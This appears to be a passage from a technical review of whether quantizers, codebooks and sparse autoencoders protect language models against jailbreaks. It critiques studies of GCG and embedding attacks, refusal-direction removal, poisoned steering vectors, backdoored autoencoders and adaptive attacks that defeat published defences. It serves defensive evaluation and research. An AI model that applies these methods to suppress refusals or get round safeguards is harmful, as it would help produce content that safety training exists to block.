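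Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, put codebooks inside transformers, the standard design for language models. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block, which processes each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and writes to. In the version that Tamkin and colleagues analysed most closely, each attention head has its own codebook, and the head's output a passes through it before reaching the residual stream:

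a → sum of the k codes cᵢ with the highest values of (a · cᵢ) / (‖a‖ ‖cᵢ‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. With k = 2 and the codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the activation (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and so does (1.8, 1.0), which has the same direction. The output changes only when a code outside the top k becomes more similar to the activation than one inside it.

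Tamkin and colleagues added the codebooks to trained models and trained the whole network further, using the straight-through estimator. With 8 codes per head from codebooks of 10,000, a model with 410 million parameters predicted the next token of Wikipedia text correctly 46.7% of the time, the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Its accuracy was 48.4% with 64 codes per head and 50.5% without codebooks. The codebooks also cut the speed of text generation by half or more.

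The channel is narrow at each head but not across the whole model. The eight codes a head passes on carry 91 bits, while the 64 numbers of 16 bits each that it would otherwise pass on carry 1,024. But the model has 16 heads in each of its 24 layers, so together they can still pass on about 35,000 bits per token. In this version, the feedforward blocks also write to the residual stream without a quantizer.

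A few codes can have a large effect on what a model writes. When Tamkin and colleagues forced eight heads to use codes associated with football, the share of generated texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 95%. A prompt that selected the right codes might redirect the model in the same way. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that discrete activations may make better defences possible, but they did not test any attacks, and no later study appears to have done so.

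### Sparse autoencoders in the residual stream

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, did test a bottleneck against jailbreaks. They inserted existing sparse autoencoders into open language models without changing the models' weights. At one layer, the autoencoder replaces the residual stream's activation h with a reconstruction ĥ:

z = ReLU( W₁h + b₁ )

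ĥ = W₂z + b₂

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned parameters, and z contains the strength of each feature. The dictionary has between 16,000 and 131,000 features, most of which have strength zero for any given token. Later layers receive only ĥ, so they lose any information the active features don't encode.

This bottleneck is sparse but not discrete. If an active feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 2.0, it adds (1.2, 1.6) to the reconstruction. If another prompt raises the strength to 2.1, the feature adds (1.26, 1.68). A codebook would either return the same vector for both prompts or jump to a different one. Because the strengths vary smoothly, an attacker can compute the gradient through the autoencoder without a stand-in. In some of the tests on Llama, the autoencoder kept only the k strongest features. The set of kept features can change abruptly, but their strengths still vary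 smoothly. The experiment can therefore test the effect of narrowing largely without the broken gradients that complicate most results on quantizers.

Saiyed and colleagues attacked six models with about 218 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. GCG optimized a 20-token suffix for 500 steps, with gradients passing through the autoencoder. BEAST, a second attack, builds a suffix token by token and keeps the most promising candidates, using the model's outputs but no gradients. For suffixes optimized on the model under test, the median attack success rate fell from 55.0% to 19.05% under GCG and from 19.35% to 9.7% under BEAST.

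The appendix lists, for each model, the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer under GCG. An "own suffix" was optimized on the version being tested, and a "transferred suffix" was optimized on the same model without the autoencoder.

| Model | Original, no suffix | Original, own suffix | With autoencoder, no suffix | With autoencoder, transferred suffix | With autoencoder, own suffix |
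|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 13.8 | 53.2 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 9B | 29.6 | 77.3 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma 27B | 52.8 | 74.8 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama 8B | 18.8 | 49.5 | 26.1 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 70B | 21.6 | 43.1 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6 | 53.2 | 16.1 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

The medians of these figures are 53.2% and 20.0%, which differ slightly from the published ones. A larger problem is that GCG barely worked on half of the defended models. On both Llama models, a suffix optimized on the defended version did worse than no suffix, and on Mistral it made no difference. On the Llama models it also did worse than the transferred suffix, which is the kind of contradiction Athalye and colleagues treat as a warning sign.

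An attacker who picked the best of the three options for each defended model would reach a median success rate of 25.0%. Against that attacker, the autoencoder would roughly halve the success rate instead of cutting it by almost two-thirds. A stronger search could reduce the benefit further.

Some of the remaining benefit is unrelated to resisting a search. With no suffix in the prompt, the autoencoder cut Mistral's rate of harmful answers from 48.6% to 16.1% and Gemma 9B's from 29.6% to 1.8%. The models may have refused more often, or the imperfect reconstruction may have made them less able to answer any prompt usefully. Saiyed and colleagues report no scores on ordinary tasks that could distinguish these explanations. On Llama 8B, the autoencoder raised the rate of harmful answers from 18.8% to 26.1%.

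### The effects of sparsity and layer

If narrowing protects a model, a narrower bottleneck should protect it more. Saiyed and colleagues varied the average number of active features in Gemma 9B and tested suffixes transferred from the original model, where the suffixes succeeded 77.3% of the time.

| Active features | 11 | 36 | 68 | 138 | 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (%) | 0.9 | 3.2 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 21.2 |

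Attack success rose steadily as the bottleneck widened. The trend was much weaker on Llama 8B, where success rose from 0.5% with 32 or 64 features to 2.3% with 128 or 256.

The position of the autoencoder mattered more. In Gemma 9B, transferred suffixes succeeded 0.9% of the time with the autoencoder at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20 and 51.4% at layer 35. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was zero at layer 7 and 59.6% at layer 23, no lower than the original model's 58.8%. Saiyed and colleagues infer that an early bottleneck disrupts the attack before its effects have fully formed, and they recommend intermediate layers as a compromise between resisting attacks and preserving the model's normal behaviour.

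Both experiments are flawed because they tested only transferred suffixes. GCG fits a suffix closely to one model, so almost any change to that model could stop the suffix from working. A sparser autoencoder changes the model more because it reconstructs less of the activation, and an autoencoder in an earlier layer leaves more layers for the change to spread through. The results may therefore reflect how much the defense changed the model rather than how hard the defended model is to attack. At the main experiment's setting for Gemma 9B, optimizing suffixes on the defended model raised the attack success rate from 9.2% to 38.1%.

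Transferred suffixes can also make a model less likely to give harmful answers. With the autoencoder at Gemma's layer 5, 12.2% of requests produced harmful answers without a suffix and 0.9% with one, so an attacker would leave the suffix out. At layer 27 of Llama 8B, the rate without a suffix was 23.9%, compared with 18.8% for the original model in the main experiment. A bottleneck at the wrong layer can apparently damage a model's safety training.

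Saiyed and colleagues ran no control that disturbed the activations by the same amount in another way, such as adding random noise as large as the autoencoder's reconstruction error. If noise stopped transferred suffixes equally well, the sparse features would not explain the effect. This control is especially important because autoencoders may not find the features that a model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features in synthetic data, although they explained about 71% of the variation.

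### Masking or a stalled search

Saiyed and colleagues argue that attacks succeeded less often because the autoencoder leaves the attacker fewer useful directions to search. They rule out gradient masking because GCG had full access to the gradient, and BEAST, which needs no gradient, also became less successful.

The BEAST results give this argument little support. On the original models, requests with a BEAST suffix succeeded 20.4% of the time on average, compared with 30.9% for the same requests without a suffix. The attack lowered the success rate even without the defence, so its lower success with the defence can't show that the defence resists a working attack.

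Even when a correct gradient is available, it can be a poor guide to which token to replace. Saiyed and colleagues compared 218 pairs of GCG runs on Llama 8B, with and without the autoencoder. The final loss, which is lower when the reply the attacker wants is more likely, was 31% higher with the autoencoder (1.08 compared with 0.82). If this loss is an average per token, the typical probability of each token in that reply fell from about 44% to 34%. The cosine similarity between successive gradients rose from 0.50 to 0.80. On Gemma 9B, the loss was 62% higher with the autoencoder, and the similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.76.

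Both changes would occur if good suffixes had become rarer, as Saiyed and colleagues believe, but also if good suffixes still existed and GCG got stuck. The gradient depends on the current suffix, so when the search stops finding better tokens and the suffix barely changes, successive gradients are similar. Saiyed and colleagues describe the higher similarity as a sign of stagnation. Stagnation can mislead a tester in the same way as masking, though it is not masking in the narrow sense.

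Their analysis of features doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Suffixes from different models activated overlapping sets of features, with an average overlap of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 between suffixes and random texts. From this they conclude that attacks converge on a shared set of features, which the autoencoder disrupts. But the random texts overlapped with one another almost as much as the suffixes did, at 0.33. The suffixes therefore differ from the random texts as a group, but the comparison doesn't establish that they are unusually alike.

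A longer search could help to separate the two explanations. Saiyed and colleagues ran GCG for 1,500 steps as well as 500 on 50 requests and reported these success rates, in per cent:

| Suffix optimized on | Tested on | Gemma 9B, 500 steps | Gemma 9B, 1,500 steps | Llama 8B, 500 steps | Llama 8B, 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Defended model | 10 | 4 | 34 | 34 |
| Defended model | Original model | 32 | 38 | 24 | 64 |

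They conclude from the first row that longer optimization doesn't easily get past the bottleneck. But optimizing longer on the original model only fits the suffix more closely to the wrong target. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports the relevant result, which is how often suffixes optimized on the defended model for 1,500 steps jailbreak that model. The second row suggests that this rate could be much higher than the rate after 500 steps. On Llama, suffixes optimized on the defended model jailbroke the original model 24% of the time after 500 steps and 64% after 1,500. The search through the autoencoder was evidently far from finished at 500 steps, when the main experiment stopped.

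Saiyed and colleagues also tested 1,500 existing jailbreak prompts, which don't depend on a search that could stall. The result depended on how they identified harmful answers. With the autoencoder, the average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to HarmBench's classifier, and from 44.8% to 41.4% according to WildGuard, another model trained to judge safety. According to a simple check for refusal phrases, the rate was 96.0% without the autoencoder and 96.9% with it. The confidence intervals overlap for all three judges, so the results are at most weak evidence of protection against these prompts.

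The features may also be unstable under attack. Saiyed and colleagues cite a finding by Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, that small changes to the input can manipulate which features appear.

### Steering with sparse features

A sparse autoencoder can also serve as a defence without acting as a bottleneck. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) strengthened features linked to refusal while the model was running. This improved the model's resistance to jailbreaks but lowered its performance on general tests, even for safe inputs.

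Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, chose the features more selectively. Their method, CC-Delta, compares a harmful request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak template. It looks only at the tokens that the two prompts share, and uses a statistical test to find the features that the template consistently strengthens or weakens. When the model runs, CC-Delta moves those features back by the average difference d, multiplied by a chosen strength α. It then adds the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct:

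h̃ = [ W₂(z + αd) + b₂ ] + [ h − (W₂z + b₂) ] = h + αW₂d

Everything that depends on z cancels, leaving the original activation plus the same fixed vector at every token. CC-Delta therefore discards no information and leaves the gradient through this step unchanged. Any protection must come from pushing the model toward refusal, so the method's success is not evidence for narrowing.

Assogba and colleagues selected features using five jailbreak templates and tested them on four models. The defence also worked against attacks they had not used to select features, including six that reword the request entirely. It balanced safety and usefulness better than a similar method that shifts ordinary activations without an autoencoder. The main drawback was that the models became worse at following instructions, roughly in step with the gain in safety. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model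 against disturbances to its own activations, reached higher peak safety on three of the four models.

They also used PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites a prompt for up to twenty rounds in response to the target's answers. CC-Delta again did better than shifting ordinary activations. However, PAIR does not adapt to the design of the defence, and the main evaluation includes no gradient search such as GCG. Since h̃ differs from h only by a constant, an attacker with the weights could run that search through CC-Delta without approximation.

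### Low-bit weights

Many people run language models with their weights, but not their activations, rounded to 8 or 4 bits. This rounding happens once, before any input arrives, so it can't remove an attacker's changes as they pass through the model. Its effect on safety depends on whether the rounding errors happen to damage the model's safeguards.

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) measured that damage in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using 300 prompts from each of four tests. Another language model judged the answers. AWQ is an alternative rounding method. The figures are percentages.

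| Behaviour | 16-bit | 8-bit | AWQ | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out deceptive requests | 42.7 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 53.7 |
| Carries out unsafe requests | 14.7 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| Follows explicit instructions | 83.3 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 82.3 |
| Answers everyday requests successfully | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.3 | 57.7 |

Plain 4-bit rounding raised the share of deceptive requests the model carried out by 11 percentage points. The model still followed explicit instructions almost as well as before, so a general loss of ability doesn't fully explain the change. The rise in unsafe answers, from 14.7% to 19.0%, is much less certain. With 300 prompts, chance could easily produce a difference of four points, and Agnihotri and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The 8-bit and AWQ versions carried out fewer unsafe requests than the original.

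They then adapted GCG to search for a suffix that would jailbreak the 4-bit model but not the 16-bit one, by making compliance more likely on the 4-bit model and less likely on the 16-bit model. They copied the rounded weights into a model that uses ordinary arithmetic, and backpropagation through that copy gave usable gradients without a straight-through estimator.

Agnihotri and colleagues also tested the suffix on 426 requests that they had not used in the search. The 4-bit model complied 44.1% of the time without the suffix and 46.2% with it, while the 16-bit model's rate fell from 35.9% to 32.6%. They used a different judge here, so these rates aren't comparable with the table. The suffix widened the gap between the two models from 8.2 to 13.6 points, mostly by lowering the 16-bit model's rate. They call the effect modest. A check for refusal phrases gave a gap of 35 points, because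 the 4-bit model often began with an agreeable phrase and then gave no harmful content.

Some requests jailbroke only the 4-bit model, so a safety test of the original doesn't cover its compressed version. Still, the evidence comes from one family of models, and it shows weakened safeguards more clearly than a new kind of attack.

### Adaptive attacks on language-model defences

The tests of sparse autoencoders used attacks designed for ordinary models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined how well such tests predict the outcome when an attacker adapts to the defence. They studied 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, in which a third party supplies text meant to take control of a model. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the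 defences.

They used several kinds of search, including one in which a language model proposes prompts and learns from their scores. That search succeeded on every HarmBench request against Circuit Breakers, the defence that had almost completely stopped the image attacks on Chameleon. Acting on internal activations therefore does not by itself make a defence safe from text attacks. Among the other defences, a filter called PIGuard did best, but attacks still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

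None of the 12 defences inserts a codebook or a sparse autoencoder, and Nasr and colleagues didn't choose them at random, so the defences' failure rate can't be applied directly to a new bottleneck. Their criticism of GCG does apply to one. They don't count an unmodified GCG run as an adaptive test, even if its gradients pass through the defence, and they consider current gradient attacks on text unreliable in general. PGD is strong enough on images that its failure on a model with good gradients is some evidence of robustness, but no automated attack on text is that strong. In one comparison on a selection of defences, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

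## Attackers who write directly to embeddings or activations

Jailbreaks written as text are hard to automate because the attacker can only choose among tokens. An attacker who can write numbers directly into a model's embeddings or hidden activations can instead follow the gradient in small steps, as in attacks on images. They also bypass every layer before the point where they write, so a quantizer affects them only if it comes after that point.

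### Before, after and between quantizers

The usual tool for changing activations is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that someone adds to a hidden activation while the model runs, for example to make it answer in French. If h is the activation, v the steering vector, α its strength and q the quantizer, later layers receive

q(h + αv) when the vector enters before the quantizer

q(h) + αv when it enters after the quantizer

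Take the codes (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation h = (0.8, 0.3) and the steering vector v = (−0.1, 0.2).

| Strength α | h + αv | Output, vector added before | Output, vector added after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, 0.3) | (1, 0) | (1.0, 0.0) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.2) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.7) | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.4) |
| 4 | (0.4, 1.1) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |

When the attacker adds the vector before the quantizer, it has no effect at strength 1. At a strength of about 1.67, the activation crosses into the cell of (0, 1) and the quantizer's output jumps. At strength 2, the attacker has moved the activation by 0.45 and the output has moved by 1.41, about three times as far. Doubling the strength to 4 doesn't change the output further. When the attacker adds the vector after the quantizer, later layers receive all of it at every strength.

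The margin condition requires a perturbation budget, but nothing sets one when attackers write directly to activations. Image attacks have a budget because the altered picture should still look like the original, but people don't see hidden activations. An attacker can raise α until the codes change, and has to stop only when the model's output becomes nonsense. A company that accepts vectors from users could set a budget by capping the vectors' norm.

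If every layer has a quantizer, a vector added after one quantizer soon passes through the next, so the attacker can only affect which codes are chosen. That may be enough to change what the model writes. In a football experiment, Tamkin and colleagues changed the subject of a model's texts by setting the codes of just eight attention heads. An attacker with a steering vector couldn't set the codes directly and would have to find a direction that leads to the right ones.

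Their design also leaves a way around the codebooks. It rounds what each attention head adds to the residual stream but not the stream itself, because deep networks train better when the stream stays intact. A steering vector added to the stream would therefore reach later layers unrounded, and only the heads' responses to it would pass through a codebook.

### Attackers who cannot remove the quantizer

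Someone who runs a model on their own machine can delete the quantizer or insert vectors after it, so a quantizer can help only against people who supply vectors to a model that someone else controls. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that steering attacks generally need direct access to the hidden states or to the process that runs the model, which most chatbot users lack. Some people who don't control the model can still supply vectors to it.

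In the retrieval systems that Fort describes, for example, an attacker who controls the document collection can write vectors into the model without being able to change the model itself.

Shared steering vectors are another way for attackers to write to activations. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026), Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues list places where people already exchange or sell them. The program llama.cpp, which runs models on personal computers, can load a downloaded vector with a single option. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts ready-made vectors for several open models, and the company Goodfire sells steering as a hosted service.

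A quantizer offers less protection when the shared files also contain code. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Poisoning*, consider an attacker who distributes a model with added code that alters the embedding layer's output for certain prompts without changing the weights or the prompt. The attack succeeded on 96.43% of harmful requests on average across six models. Yuan and colleagues call for integrity checks on embeddings, and snapping each embedding to the nearest token would be one. But such code could also alter the snapped result, so the host would have to snap the embeddings after any untrusted code had run.

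*Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026) describes a similar attack hidden in steering packages, and a defence that intercepts changes to the residual stream while the model runs. An attacker can also supply the bottleneck itself, since *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* shows that a sparse autoencoder can contain a backdoor.

### Tokens and embeddings compared

Ordinary language models provide a natural experiment on discretization. The vocabulary acts as a codebook, because an attacker who writes text can only produce the embeddings of its tokens, while one who writes embeddings directly can use any vector. Comparing how well the two attacks work on the same model suggests how much the restriction hinders the attacker.

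Fort measured this as control over the exact output. He took random texts, added a vector to the embeddings of the first few tokens, and optimized the vector to make the model continue with a randomly chosen sequence. He set no limit on the vector's size. The table gives the longest sequence he could force half of the time by controlling one token's embedding.

| Model | Numbers per embedding | Output tokens controlled |
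|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 512 | 24 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 1,024 | 70 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 105 |
| Phi-1, 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 43 |

In the smallest model, the attack was just as strong with 100 other tokens between the altered embedding and the output. With 2,000 tokens in between, one embedding still controlled about eight output tokens. Fort also reports that attacks on later layers worked equally well.

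For comparison, Fort attacked the smallest model by replacing tokens. The search took each position in turn, tried every token in the vocabulary, and kept the best one. It needed about eight input tokens to force one output token, so one freely chosen embedding gave as much control over the output as about 200 tokens. An embedding in this model can hold about 500 times as many bits as a token, which explains most of the difference. Per bit, tokens were more efficient, needing about 8 bits of input to control each bit of output, compared with 22 for embeddings. Fort concludes that tokenization is in some sense "a very powerful defense".

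The size of the gap is uncertain because the token search never revisited an earlier choice, and a better search might need fewer than eight tokens. The number of bits needed was between 15 and 25 for the Pythia models but 49 for Phi-1, so it varies more than Fort suggests in calling it remarkably constant.

Dictating exact text is also much harder than a jailbreak, which mainly has to turn a refusal into compliance. If Fort's figure for tokens also applied to a codebook inside the model, a 14-bit code would control less than two bits of output. That is far too little to dictate a sentence, but it might be enough to reverse a refusal.

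In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) tested jailbreaks by appending freely optimized embeddings to harmful requests, leaving the weights unchanged. On four open models, at least 99.4% of requests eventually produced an answer without a refusal phrase, even when the attacker controlled only a single embedding. The attack took less computation than removing the safety training by fine-tuning, and succeeded at least as often.

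These rates favor the attacker because a request counted as a success if any answer produced during the optimization passed the test. On Llama 2, the rate was 68.5% when only the first answer that began in the intended way counted. An answer without a refusal phrase can also be harmless.

*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, in which an attack succeeded only if two language models both judged the answer harmful. It compared the attack of Schwinn and colleagues with GCG, BEAST and a new attack that changes the embeddings of the request itself. The table gives success rates in per cent on 520 harmful requests.

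| Model | Request's own embeddings changed | Embeddings appended | Tokens appended (GCG) | Tokens appended (BEAST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 78.7 | 46.2 | 29.0 | 24.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 71.7 | 49.2 | 37.5 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.7 | 18.3 | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.6 | 18.1 | 23.5 | 15.2 |

The new attack succeeded about twice as often as GCG on Llama 2 and almost nine times as often on Qwen3. But it made up to four attempts at each request, with a different target reply each time, so the restriction to tokens doesn't explain the whole gap. Li and colleagues report the first attempt's results only as the share of answers with no refusal phrase. By that cruder measure, the first attempt did worse than GCG on Vicuna (47.7% compared with 81.4%) and Llama 2, but better on the other two models.

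On Llama 3.2, appending embeddings worked less well than appending tokens found by GCG. Every token has an embedding, so the best attack with embeddings would do at least as well as the best attack with the same number of tokens. The figures for appended embeddings therefore probably understate what such an attack can do.

### Changes within a token's cell

The new attack changes the request's embeddings only slightly, but enough to make the models answer. When Li and colleagues replaced each altered embedding with the nearest token, they recovered every request exactly as written, so no change had moved an embedding out of its original token's cell.

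Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, found that changing embeddings directly can also make a model safer. Their method adds random noise to a prompt's embeddings, has a moderation service score the resulting answers for harm, and moves the embeddings in the direction that lowers the score. On 2,000 adversarial prompts, it reduced the number of answers flagged as harmful from 218 to zero for Llama 3.1, and to zero for three other models. For the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, the number fell from 278 to 59. The altered embeddings always decoded to the original tokens.

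Saglam and Kalogerias explain that tokens have large cells because a vocabulary has only about 100,000 points in a space of more than 1,000 dimensions. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives measurements for BERT-tiny, a very small language model. Turning a typical token's embedding into its nearest neighbour's requires changing at least one number by 0.106. For the closest pair in the vocabulary, the figure is 0.030. If the quantizer measured distance the same way, an attacker could shift every number in the typical embedding by up to 0.053, half the distance to the neighbour, without leaving the cell.

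Snapping each embedding to the nearest token would erase these changes, so the rest of the model would receive the original embeddings and produce its usual output. Finding a better gradient would not help the attacker, so against changes this small, snapping resists the attack rather than merely obscuring it. It would also cancel the safety improvement that Saglam and Kalogerias achieved.

An attacker who knows about the snapping step would push embeddings into other cells, but this amounts to choosing other tokens. At best, then, snapping limits an embedding attacker to what they could do by sending text, and text attacks defeated most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

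Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, optimized one embedding, which didn't start from any particular token, to keep a reasoning model from finishing its answer. When they placed it in front of 50 mathematics problems, a version of Llama reached the 4,000-token limit every time, compared with 2% of the time without it. When they snapped the embedding to the nearest token, the attack's loss typically returned to its level before the optimization. Adding noise during the search or snapping repeatedly did not fully prevent this.

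Zhang and colleagues got around this by altering the model's embedding table, storing the harmful vector as the entry for a trigger phrase. The attack then succeeded every time on four models. The change in effect added the vector to the codebook, so snapping can't remove it.

Even if the attack fails after snapping, some other sequence of tokens might still have the same effect. On Chameleon, images found through one tokenizer shortcut never worked with the real quantizer, but images found through the other often did.

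Saglam and Kalogerias also ran their method in reverse, but it didn't produce meaningfully harmful answers. They take this as indirect evidence that safety training protects the area around a normal prompt. But Li and colleagues, using exact gradients on other models, found harmful answers within that area. Saglam and Kalogerias also offer a simpler explanation: most answers already score close to zero for harm, so random changes to the embeddings don't show which direction would raise the score. ZOO failed against thermometer encoding for much the same reason, because it found no slope to follow.

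### Refusal directions and poisoned steering vectors

Chameleon converts all user input, both text and images, into tokens. Rando and colleagues bypassed that step by changing the model's activations after it. They used example prompts to find a direction in the activations responsible for refusals, and subtracted it while the model ran. With 20 examples, this jailbroke 81.3% of requests and cut refusals from 77.5% to 2.5%. The success rate was 73.8% with 10 examples, but only 5.0% with one. This is direct evidence that a quantizer at the input does not stop an attacker who changes the activations after it. The Circuit Breakers defense, which acts on the activations themselves, reduced the success rate with 20 examples to 5.0%.

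Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed that an attacker can hide a similar change in a steering vector that someone else installs. People usually compute such a vector from pairs of texts, one with the desired property and one without:

v = (average activation with the property) − (average activation without it)

The attacker publishes text pairs for computing a vector with a harmless purpose, such as making a model answer in Spanish, but first replaces about 4–6% of the tokens with similar words. These replacements turn the vector partly toward the direction that suppresses refusals. Its cosine similarity with that direction rose from at most 0.10 to between 0.22 and 0.59. Recomputing the vector from the published texts gives the same result, so this check doesn't reveal the attack.

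The study covered two models and four harmless properties for each. With the poisoned vectors, the models answered between 20% and 55% of harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with clean vectors. In most cases, the poisoned vectors still produced the advertised property about as reliably as the clean ones. A language model that checked the texts for signs of tampering flagged only 17 of 960.

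A quantizer placed after the steering step would have difficulty separating the two effects. In seven of the eight cases, the poisoned vector was between 0.96 and 1.20 times as long as the clean one. Cells wide enough to absorb the poisoned vector would therefore probably absorb the clean one too, and steering would stop working. The vectors differ in direction, but the margin reflects this difference only if the cells happen to be wider in the direction of refusal than in others.

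Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested a defence that does use direction. If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the defender replaces the vector with

v − (v · r) r

With r = (1, 0), for example, the vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8). The defence removed about 82% of the poisoned vectors' advantage over clean ones and barely affected the advertised property. It involves no rounding and hides no gradient. In the case where the original attack had worked best, an attacker who adapted by keeping the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal-suppressing direction at or below 0.10 regained only 3% of the advantage.

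### Steering a quantized hidden layer

No published experiment appears to have tested steering vectors against a model with quantized hidden activations. The closest are *Steering Under Compression* (2026), which studies how well steering works on a model with compressed weights, and *One Vector or Many?* (2026), which tests whether a steering method fitted to the original model still works on the compressed one. Both concern weight compression, so neither tests whether a codebook in the path of the steering vector would remove the vector's effect.

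The prediction that a hidden codebook would absorb small steering vectors is therefore inferred from the geometry of its cells and from the results for token embeddings. Those results may overstate the protection a codebook would give. A vocabulary leaves most of its space empty, but training places a codebook's entries where activations are common, so the cells could be much smaller relative to a useful steering vector. Steering vectors also have to be strong enough to change the model's behaviour, whereas Li and colleagues' embedding attacks included a penalty that kept the changes small.

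A direct test would compare a model that has a codebook in one hidden layer with a version retrained without it. The tester would add vectors of increasing strength before and after the codebook, and measure both the attack success rate and the loss of ordinary ability. The tester should optimize the vectors against the codebook model using a straight-through gradient, because vectors designed for a continuous model might fail only because they weren't adapted to the codebook. If the codebook gives real protection, a vector added before it should reduce ordinary ability more than one that achieves the same attack success rate in the continuous version. A vector added after the codebook should work about equally well in both models.
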